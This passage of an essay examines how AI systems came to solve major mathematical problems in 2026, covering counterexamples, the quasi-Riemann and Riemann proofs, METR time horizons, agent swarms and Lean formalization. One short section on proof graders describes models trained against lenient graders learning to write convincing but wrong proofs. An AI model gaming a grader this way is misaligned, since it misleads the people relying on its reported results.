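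Erdős had kept one number system and used more and more primes, whereas the model kept the same primes and enlarged the system. Will Sawin explains that people were unlikely to try this because any single system, however large, gives the same bound that Erdős got, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size. He thought of letting the size grow but found the prospect "very scary", because such calculations take a long time and often fail.

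The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Within days, Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raised it to 1.014 by sharpening every step. One change was to let the primes break up less completely, which makes suitable towers much easier to build. Ignoring constant factors, the earlier exponent guarantees twice as many unit-distance pairs as points only when the number of points has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, but with Sawin's exponent 22 digits are enough. By June, *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026), written by a non-specialist, had turned the choice of Sawin's parameters into a computer search.

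The proof is a clear case of applying existing methods to a new problem. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used an argument much like step 2 for another purpose, and other mathematicians had already built towers with suitable primes. The model's own contribution was the idea of using this work to answer a question about points in a plane, which Arul Shankar considers original. Bloom suggests that some people in the field may be a little disappointed that the proof brings no powerful new geometric tools.

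Melanie Matchett Wood doubts that even the transfer was beyond people. She believes the experts who commented on the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if somebody had brought them together to look for one, but nobody had a reason to. If she is right, finding the counterexample required a willingness to search in an unpromising place but no new ideas.

### Ideas measured in hints

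Gowers suggests in the same collection measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. Suppose the hints take k bits, and experts who have them need time t to reconstruct the proof. Without the hints, the experts could try every possible set, so the total time would be roughly 2^k + t.

For unit distances, the hints might include looking for a counterexample, generalising Erdős's grid, and letting the number systems grow while the primes stay small. Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short, because most of the hints are standard advice. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem, the number of *different* distances among n points, would need a much longer list.

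If Gowers is right, transfer and invention differ in degree, and computing power can partly replace inspiration. A thousand attempts can replace about 10 bits of hints, and a million can replace about 20, but 40 bits would take a trillion attempts. Better attempts that used less computing power would then have been enough to bring the problems needing the shortest hints within reach between July 2025 and May 2026, without models gaining a new faculty. Gowers calls this wild speculation, and nobody has yet measured the hints for any real proof.

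### Gowers's analysis in August

Gowers at first misheard the news and spent an evening believing that AI had proved the unit distance conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things, with some luck.

Gowers (2026) returned to this question in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* on August 12, days after OpenAI announced its ten results. He noted that models could also prove difficult statements, but that nearly all the most famous problems they had solved were settled by counterexamples. Before accepting that models are especially good at finding counterexamples, he wanted a definition of a counterexample and a reason why models would be suited to finding them.

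A counterexample is harder to define than it seems. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. This refutes the claim that, for every number N, some odd number larger than N is not such a sum. His proof shows that the claim fails for some N, so a literal definition would count that N as a counterexample. That is absurd, because his effort went into proving something about all large odd numbers, and finding N was a minor part of the work.

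His own remarks in May offer a possible reason. A model has less need than a mathematician to ration its time, so it can work hard on a statement that is probably false. Shankar found that the model spent most of its recorded reasoning on unit distances trying to disprove the conjecture, which is consistent with this explanation.

In August, Gowers also gave a reason to think that models still lacked something. If they were better than all humans at every part of mathematics, their speed would produce "much more of a flood of results". OpenAI's October release brought that flood eight weeks later, and Leech and colleagues classed only about a fifth of its results as counterexamples. Even if Gowers's problem of definition makes that share uncertain, it is too low to fit the theory that models mainly find strange objects.

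The flood of results in October removed the evidence Gowers had been using, because nobody could still point to a trickle of results as a sign that models lacked some essential ability. It doesn't prove that models are better than people at everything, since a system with large gaps in its abilities could also produce a flood. This system left about nine in ten of its problems unsolved, and mathematicians had written the questions it was answering.

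### The quasi-Riemann theorem

The October result that drew the most attention concerns the Riemann zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and a standard method extends it to complex numbers. Its zeros, the values of s at which it equals 0, control how evenly the primes are spread. All the zeros that matter lie in a strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, as Cook (2026), in *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis*, states it, is that they all have real part exactly ½.

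The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that the zeros stay some fixed distance away from the edges of the strip. Until October, nobody could rule out zeros anywhere in the strip except in a sliver along each edge that narrows with height. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that no zero has real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has real part below 1/8 either, so the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

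Each zero adds a wave to the count of primes, and zeros further to the right add larger waves. The theorem therefore limits the error in the predicted number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the two limits there are about 10²¹ and 10¹².

Number theorists thought the theorem was extraordinary. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who called the implications "staggering" because most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. Leech and colleagues cite Frank Calegari's view that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis.

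The same experts found few new concepts in the proof. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It relies partly on tools that Dunn and Radziwiłł had built for a different problem. In Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, Dunn says he had not expected to see them there. Leech and colleagues cite a blunter verdict on its originality, "nothing much". They also note that the paper proves a new sieve, a technique for isolating primes, though it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

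These judgements are compatible because some are about how strong the theorem is and others are about where its parts came from. Together they count against the belief that famous problems stay open because they need new concepts. This problem didn't need any, although mathematicians had long expected it to, according to Quanta Magazine. Nobody can be sure that a problem needs new ideas until somebody has solved it, so confident claims that particular problems were out of reach without them were partly guesses.

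Other parts of the October release follow the same pattern. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he had used several times, replacing a geometric shape with a related object from the theory of dynamical systems. OpenAI's model used the trick in its solutions to two problems that Sauer says could hardly be further apart. He calls the solutions "deeply creative", although the trick was not new.

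### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The full hypothesis is a harder test, because its proof shows some evidence of invention. The proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for function fields, a simpler setting where the corresponding hypothesis had already been proved.

A small case shows what Stepanov's argument does. Take the equation y² = x³ + 1, but keep only remainders after division by 7. Of the 49 possible pairs (x, y), 11 are solutions. The function-field version of the hypothesis guarantees that for a prime p the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p, which is about 5.3 when p is 7. Stepanov's method proves guarantees of this kind in three steps:

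1. Construct a polynomial that is not zero everywhere but has a zero of high multiplicity m at each x that belongs to a solution. For example, (x − 2)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 2.
2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity. At most d/m values of x can therefore belong to solutions, which gives an upper limit.
3. Find an upper limit for a companion equation in the same way. Here it is 3y² = x³ + 1, which has 3 solutions. The two equations always have 2p solutions between them, in this case 14, so an upper limit for one is a lower limit for the other.

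Multiplicity makes the limit sharp, and mathematicians check the multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers have no useful derivative, so the method had no obvious counterpart for the original Riemann hypothesis.

Levent Alpöge's account of how he and Claude found a substitute appears at length in Mowshowitz. His letter includes a timeline that Claude compiled, and these are its main dates.

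| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| October 6 | OpenAI's release includes an argument that Alpöge recognises as Stepanov's method without multiplicity |
| October 9 | A finding that repeated derivatives of a certain function are divisible by high powers of some primes |
| From October 19 | Work on a new proof for function fields that depends only on whether one quantity is positive or negative |
| October 20 | A switch to a weighted sum over the powers of primes |
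| November 16 | A proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis |

The work took 41 days. Alpöge says it was his plan to combine two very different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, one of which was already new and surprising. He says he also guided the work to the right setting for carrying them over to the whole numbers, and that Claude then went far ahead of him. The setting involves automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions, and Alpöge admits he has little mastery of the kind the proof needs.

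Alpöge singles out Claude's suggestion to use a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is a known way to turn one automorphic form into another, and each lift can serve part of the purpose that multiplicity serves in Stepanov's argument. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude's chain would have about √X lifts, or a million when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

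*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the finished proof into three parts. First, the chains of lifts, with much other machinery, give an upper bound on a weighted sum over primes throughout certain very long ranges. Second, a zero with real part above ½ would contradict that bound, so none exists. Third, the zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is ½, so a zero to the left would have a partner to the right, and every zero must lie on the line. An upper bound alone is therefore enough, as in Stepanov's argument.

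Theta lifts are an old tool, but a chain of them whose length grows with the problem looks more like a new method than a borrowed one. It is the best candidate for an invention by an AI in 2026. A cautious number theorist might not rely much on this example yet, because hardly anyone understands the argument.

Lean has verified that the proof is correct, but people are still working out why it works. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI models. It reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses stated in classical terms, but does not yet prove any of them outright. Part of Alpöge's account paraphrases Claude's summary of steps he doesn't know well. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio sees most of the number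 theory of the past 50 years in the argument, which suggests that the proof also transfers a great deal from existing work.

How to divide the credit between people and AI is just as uncertain. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, while Alpöge had worked with Claude for months. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), on the blog Persiflage, Calegari says he can't tell how much of Alpöge's record reflects skill in steering AI and how much reflects better models and more computing power, but he expects both matter. The only account of who supplied what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. Even by that account, a person recognised the old method in OpenAI's new argument and decided where to take it.

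### Posing questions

The Riemann hypothesis and the other famous problems that AI solved had all been posed before 2026. The Birch Test concerns the ability to come up with such problems. To pass, an AI must produce a precise and worthwhile conjecture without human steering. No major AI conjecture had passed by November 2026, and the starling-like pattern in elliptic curves is only one of the failures He describes. In his own early work, he trained a neural network that predicted certain numbers describing geometric shapes very accurately, but it gave him no new statement to prove. A Google DeepMind project found new relations between properties of knots, but these were not hard enough to pass, because the researchers could prove the result themselves. Another project, on equations for fluids, involved too much expert steering.

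A result from the summer of 2026 comes close in a different way, because Claude answered a question nobody had asked it and a specialist found the answer worth pursuing. Somebody asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed but proved something else about the zeta function. Anthropic calls this an unintended byproduct and reports that Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine describes in Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* how he confirmed the result by a more intuitive route and then went further. The result doesn't pass the test, however, because it is a theorem and not a conjecture.

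Some of He's colleagues think AI can never be creative enough to pass. He is neutral, because solving open problems already takes creativity and he sees no reason why founding new fields should be fundamentally different. Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon be good at formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. There is little evidence either way. Mathematicians can reject a wrong proof as soon as somebody finds the gap, but they may need years to learn whether a conjecture was a good one. Most of the AI work of 2026 also started from lists of existing problems.

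### What was missing in 2025

Posing questions is the one ability that AI has still not clearly shown, but its absence can't explain the interval. People supplied the questions both before and after the results began to arrive in May 2026.

Invention does not explain the progress either, for a similar reason. The unit distance and quasi-Riemann proofs needed little or no invention, so a model incapable of it could in principle have found them. If the chain of theta lifts proves to be a new method, models may have become inventive by November, but that was six months after the interval ended.

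A weaker version of the explanation, that earlier models were limited in applying techniques from one field to another, is still plausible. GPT-5 could already suggest a useful function for a quantum proof in 2025, so it had some of this ability, but perhaps too little for major problems. Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on quantum parallel repetition about a month before OpenAI announced its solution, and the model made little progress. OpenAI's unreleased model then started where Yuen's 2016 paper had stopped and added techniques that specialists in other fields probably knew. The two attempts may have differed greatly in computing time, so they don't show that the newer model had better ideas. It may just have been able to pursue more unpromising ideas for longer.

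## Whether research tasks were too long

A strong student can solve an olympiad problem in an hour or two, while a research problem can take a mathematician months. If AI models tend to go wrong after a few hours of work, that difference could explain the interval between olympiad gold medals and research results. The models of July 2025 would already have had the necessary skill, but would have made a fatal mistake in any research-length argument.

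### How errors accumulate

Suppose a proof has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If the steps aren't checked, the proof is right with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step proof is right 37% of the time and a 1,000-step proof about once in 23,000 attempts.

| Chance that a step is right | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length with an even chance of success |
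|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | About 6,900 steps |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors can handle proofs ten times as long. Its success rate on a given long proof can rise far more than tenfold, in this case from one in 23,000 to more than one in three. Someone who saw only the finished proofs might think the model had suddenly gained an ability, even though its reliability had been improving steadily for a year.

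Checking changes these numbers a great deal. Suppose a checker catches a fraction c of the errors, never rejects a correct step, and makes the model redo whatever it rejects. The chance that an accepted step is right then rises from p to p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)). For a model that is 99% reliable, this gives:

| Share of errors caught | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
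| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The timing of checks also matters. With a perfect check after every step, the model has to redo only about ten steps in a 1,000-step proof. If the only check comes at the end, it needs 23,000 complete attempts on average, or 23 million steps.

Real proofs fit this calculation only roughly. A step can be valid without helping to complete the proof, and a proof checker won't flag it. A model that misunderstands a definition will probably misunderstand it again on the next try, so its errors aren't independent. But the arithmetic shows that length alone needn't stop a model that can find and repair its own mistakes.

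### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They estimated each model's horizon by timing people on a set of tasks and giving the model the same tasks. Horizons were then doubling about every seven months.

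The pace has since increased. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The figures for Claude Opus in this table come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Date | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
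| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Public models, on new and harder tasks | Up to 27 hours |

The longer time horizons are much less certain than the early ones. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there are few very long tasks and that the figures for how long they take humans are more often guesses.

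The trend implies a horizon of a little under two hours in July 2025, which is about right for an olympiad problem, but it predicts research results far too late. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimates that a typical mathematics paper takes 0.37 years of full-time research, or about 740 hours if a working year has 2,000. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would need about 17 more months to get from 27 hours to 740. The first results the size of a paper should therefore appear in spring 2028, but there were already hundreds by October 2026.

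Measurement error is not enough to explain the discrepancy. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Even if both corrections lengthened the horizons as much as possible, they would bring the predicted date forward by only about six months. The reanalysis barely changed the doubling time. Unreleased models are ahead of the public ones that METR tested, but their lead would have to be about a year and a half to explain the discrepancy.

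In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) argues for a correction in the opposite direction, comparing METR-style estimates with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons for research work are that short, the mathematical results of 2026 are even harder to explain by task length in human hours.

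### Why software horizons transfer loosely to proofs

The mismatch probably comes more from using a measure based mostly on software tasks. METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are self-contained, and a two-hour task is one that a new hire with little context could finish in two hours. A mathematician's 740 hours include a lot of reading, and a model that has already learned the literature can skip much of it.

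A proof also has to meet a stricter standard than a program, because one serious gap makes it fail, while a program can have faults and still pass its tests. METR found that models did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test. On the other hand, a system doesn't need a 50% success rate on open problems, and one that solves one problem in a hundred is very useful if the attempts are cheap to run and someone can tell which attempt worked.

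Even in software, a task's difficulty for AI may not rise evenly with the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Beyond that, difficulty rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has drawn the equivalent curve for mathematics. Doing so for open problems would be difficult because nobody has solved one, so there are no human times to plot.

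### The Navier–Stokes run

The best-documented long run is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous. The prize question is whether a fluid in three dimensions that starts moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time (a singularity). Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth the motion out.

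A proof of any one of four statements settles the official Navier–Stokes problem. Statements A and B are that a fluid with no external force on it always stays smooth. Statements C and D are that a fluid under a smooth external force can develop a singularity. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof of C and D, which leaves open whether a fluid with no external force on it can develop a singularity.

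Allowing a force may sound like cheating, but the force has to be smooth. For a fluid with density 1, velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, the force is

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

The four terms on the right describe acceleration, the fluid carrying its own momentum, pressure and friction. It's easy to choose a motion u that reaches infinite speed and calculate the force f it requires, but that force normally becomes infinite too. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inwards, getting thinner, longer and faster. The terms on the right grow without limit but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. The fluid's total energy also stays finite.

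People had already done much of the groundwork. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who built singularities by combining an infinite series of smooth layers. The combined force was not smooth, so their results did not solve the prize version of the problem. The agents had to find a way to make the force smooth, which is a much shorter task than starting from the equations alone.

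OpenAI began on September 1, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The run went roughly like this:

1. OpenAI launched groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove A and B and others C and D.
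2. One of the easier problems was the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, and with no external force. Nearly 100 agents found a singularity in about 50 hours.
3. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It also switched them to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.
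4. After the groups had explored different approaches, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each and put them into new prompts.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

| | Navier–Stokes | All problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
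| Output tokens | About 130 billion | About 300 billion |

The 88 hours include the time spent on Euler, so the agents had the Euler result for at most about 38 of them. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to that of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, while the Euler proof used a completely different one. Buckmaster and Alpöge were working on related problems, and a dispute between them and OpenAI over credit followed.

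Willison (2026) calculates that the 300 billion tokens would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About $6.5 million of that would have been for Navier–Stokes. Binder estimates that the computing for the Navier–Stokes solution cost $2.7 million, compared with an average of $110 for nine other problems with usable data.

### Three days on the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

A much smaller company settled the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in less than a week. The conjecture concerns how many times a quantum computer and an ordinary computer each have to read a random string of 0s and 1s to answer a yes-or-no question about it.

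The conjecture itself is about polynomials. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence, gives this example with four bits, each 0 or 1:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. The influences of x₁ and x₂ are 0.02 each, because flipping one of them changes f only when the other is 1. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial of low degree has values that stay between 0 and 1 and vary appreciably, then some bit has substantial influence, however many bits there are.

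After a quantum computer has read its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of this kind with degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can predict that probability for most inputs by reading the influential bits first. The number of bits it has to read grows like a fixed power of T, so the quantum computer can't have an exponential advantage on random inputs.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture had been open since 2008. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong. PSI ran several copies of an unreleased Anthropic model and had a complete proof during the third day, and the proof passed Lean's checks. PSI then gave the system related problems, and it improved the theorem twice while working on them. Like the Navier–Stokes proof, this one builds on earlier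 work by several mathematicians. PSI hasn't said how many copies it used, so the work could have taken anything from a few agents thinking for days to a very large group.

### Research problems that were short for a machine

OpenAI's October results are hard to reconcile with the idea that research needs very long runs. Most came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent reported, and the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The gold-level models of July 2025 had four and a half hours for each olympiad paper. The comparison is inexact because the earlier and later models could do different things with an hour of computation, but it suggests that the earlier models were limited by more than time.

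The October release shows that hundreds of research problems were short for a machine. This refutes the strict version of the explanation, that research problems as a class were out of reach because people need months for them. But the roughly 9% of problems that produced a result were probably the shorter ones, so length may still explain why many of the other 91% did not.

Human working time looks like the wrong measure of difficulty, as the First Proof results had already suggested. Daniel Litt said in an interview with Epoch AI that he doesn't much like thinking about difficulty that way.

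In a broader check, Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in paper titles and abstracts, then counted how many had been solved since May 2026.

| Rank | Solved since May 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 50% |
| 11–30 | 4 | 20% |
| 31–100 | 23 | 33% |
| 101–300 | 63 | 32% |

The most-studied problems were not the last that AI solved, which suggests that the human effort already spent on a problem is not a good guide to its length for a machine. Binder notes that the top ten may have benefited from extra effort by the companies, and mentions are only a rough measure of hours worked. Still, there is no sign in the other three groups that more attention from mathematicians makes a problem harder for AI.

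A problem can stay open for decades even if its solution isn't long. Mathematicians may have been looking in the wrong place, or nobody who knew the right technique may have tried it, which is roughly what happened with the unit distance problem. The time a problem has been open is therefore weak evidence of how many correct steps in a row a solver needs.

### Depth and breadth

More computation can increase either serial depth or parallel breadth. Depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before. Breadth is the amount of work that can happen at the same time. Ten thousand agents can test 10,000 ideas in an hour, but they need at least 100 hours to finish a chain of 100 dependent one-hour steps.

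Running many copies of a model that don't communicate is a poor substitute for making the model more reliable. If the model that gets 99% of its steps right has no checker until the end, 10,000 independent copies have a 35% chance of producing at least one correct proof of 1,000 steps. Doubling the length squares the number of attempts needed, so their chance of completing a proof of 2,000 steps is about one in 54,000.

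Dividing the work is far more effective. If the 1,000-step proof breaks into ten lemmas of 100 steps, and a checker can test each lemma separately, each one needs fewer than three attempts on average. That is about 2,700 steps instead of 23 million, and ten agents could work on the lemmas in parallel. But somebody first has to find the right lemmas, which may be the hardest part of the problem.

In the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI mostly used more agents in parallel rather than having each one work for longer. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need about 41 years to write the 130 billion tokens that the group wrote in under four days. The run used a hundred times as many agents as the Euler run but took less than twice as long. Some of the work was still sequential, because the later prompts drew on the Euler result and the agents then built on one another's findings. OpenAI's account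 doesn't include a comparison with a smaller group working for longer, so we can't tell from it how many of the 10,000 agents were necessary.

The October release added another kind of breadth, usually by assigning one agent to each problem. This produces more theorems but doesn't make any single proof easier to find. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence for depth. Alpöge and Claude worked on it for 41 days, and an argument they recognised at the start led to the setting in which they completed the proof.

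Large groups of agents can't have ended the interval, because the unit distance result came more than three months before the Navier–Stokes run and one model produced it in a single attempt. The remaining part of the explanation is reliability. By May 2026 a model could apparently follow a difficult argument for long enough, with few enough uncorrected errors, to finish some problems that mathematicians cared about. That requires making fewer mistakes, getting better at noticing them, or both.

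## Whether feedback was missing

A model training on contest problems can learn whether it was right because the answers are already known, which isn't true of open problems. Perhaps the models of 2025 had trained only on problems with known answers, and models could not produce research results until developers found another way to tell good mathematics from bad. If so, a new source of feedback should have appeared shortly before May 2026, when the results began.

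### What a model can learn from

| Feedback | Who or what provides it | What it can train |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer matches a known one | A program that holds the answer | Reaching correct answers, by any route |
| Every step of the proof holds up | Lean, a person or another model | Writing complete arguments |
| The result is interesting | Mathematicians, often over years | Choosing questions, definitions and conjectures |

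Matching a final answer is the easiest kind of feedback to provide, but it works only when somebody has already solved the problem and the solution ends in something like a number or a formula. Checking a proof requires a statement to prove but no known solution. AlphaProof trained this way on tens of millions of statements without being given their proofs, and the same check works on open problems.

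Feedback on whether a result is interesting is slow and scarce. GPT-5 proved a conjecture about trees in 2025. The paper that left it open had drawn three citations in ten years, too few to teach a model much. No AI had passed the Birch Test for conjectures by November 2026. But people chose the problems throughout 2026, so models could produce valued results without learning to judge value. A lack of feedback on interest therefore can't explain the interval, and the explanation depends on how well models could get their proofs checked.

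### Gold medals without a proof checker

The 2025 gold medals for natural-language proofs suggest that models can learn to write proofs without Lean. OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their training only in general terms and did not explain what judged the proofs.

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published one method, in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). It works roughly like this:

1. Experts score proofs written by a model. A complete proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0.
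2. A grading model learns to predict the scores and to list the faults in each proof.
3. A further check tests whether the listed faults are real, because a grader could give the right score for invented reasons.
4. A proof-writing model trains on the grader's scores. It also earns a reward for assessing its own proof accurately, which encourages it to repair gaps before it submits anything.
5. For new proofs that are hard to grade, DeepSeek runs the grader many times and uses the combined verdicts to train a better grader.

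The resulting model reached gold level on the 2025 olympiad problems, so a way to train on ordinary proofs was public four months into the interval. OpenAI and Google DeepMind presumably had something comparable by July, so the models of 2025 had at least some feedback on proofs.

Their feedback may still have been too unreliable for research. Suppose a grader accepts every correct proof and a small share of the wrong ones. The table shows the share of accepted proofs that are correct.

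| Share of the model's proofs that are correct | Grader accepts 5% of wrong proofs | Accepts 0.1% | Accepts none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% | 100% |

A grader that accepts 5% of wrong proofs is good enough for problems the model solves half the time. On problems the model solves once in a hundred attempts, five out of six rewards go to wrong proofs, so the model learns to write convincing mistakes. First Proof's referees repeatedly found such mistakes in 2026. Jiang and colleagues also argue that a critique from a trained model is weaker evidence than a proof assistant's check.

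Several imperfect checks can do better than one. When Claude found its unexpected result about the zeta function in the summer of 2026, it had subagents review the proofs, search for counterexamples and prove the result from scratch, according to Anthropic. They also downloaded 54 papers to see whether anybody had found it before. Proving a result again is probably a better test than rereading the proof, because a fresh attempt is less likely to repeat the same mistake. Claude also worked with a staff member on a Lean version, but much of the checking was in ordinary language.

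### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Lean can reduce the share of wrong proofs accepted to nearly zero, but only for mathematics that someone has written in Lean. Translating long proofs into Lean was impractical until 2026. As late as May, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a paper from Meta that claimed to have formalized 26 textbooks was full of errors. In early September, Anthropic announced that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days.

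Human checking of the same theorem had been slow. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Several mathematicians reviewed it intensively, and two months in, one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with Richard Taylor.

Claude's early attempts at the formalization also failed. The agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a shared map of theorem statements and their dependencies. Agents can use the map to choose what to prove next. Dozens of agents worked in parallel from August 7 to 17 and wrote about six billion tokens, roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI's agents wrote for Navier–Stokes.

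Lean could reject a bad proof, but it couldn't detect that the lemma an agent was trying to prove was false. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. Agents also corrected each other's plans. On the third day, one agent's plan assumed that the coefficients of certain series had bounded denominators. After another agent objected, the first worked through an example, found that the denominators grew without limit, and dropped its plan.

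The agents greatly overestimated how long some of the work would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish a theorem by Barry Mazur that the proof needs. They finished it that evening. People wrote only the one-line statement of Fermat's theorem, and otherwise occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement.

The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that Fermat's Last Theorem was the only one left on a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges for formalizers. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the theorem himself, ran out of memory when he first tried to compile Claude's code, but succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand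 says Claude did it*, he says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. It matters for what it shows about formalization.

Many of the intermediate theorems are narrower than their published versions. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare the code with the original papers and found that some results apply only to Frey curves, the curves that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would produce. The comparison established no mathematical error. But a mathematician who needs one of those theorems in full can't take it from this code, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of the code isn't yet in a form suitable for Mathlib. These limitations give some support to Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who are optimistic about AI in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* but fear that hasty mass formalization would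 do lasting damage.

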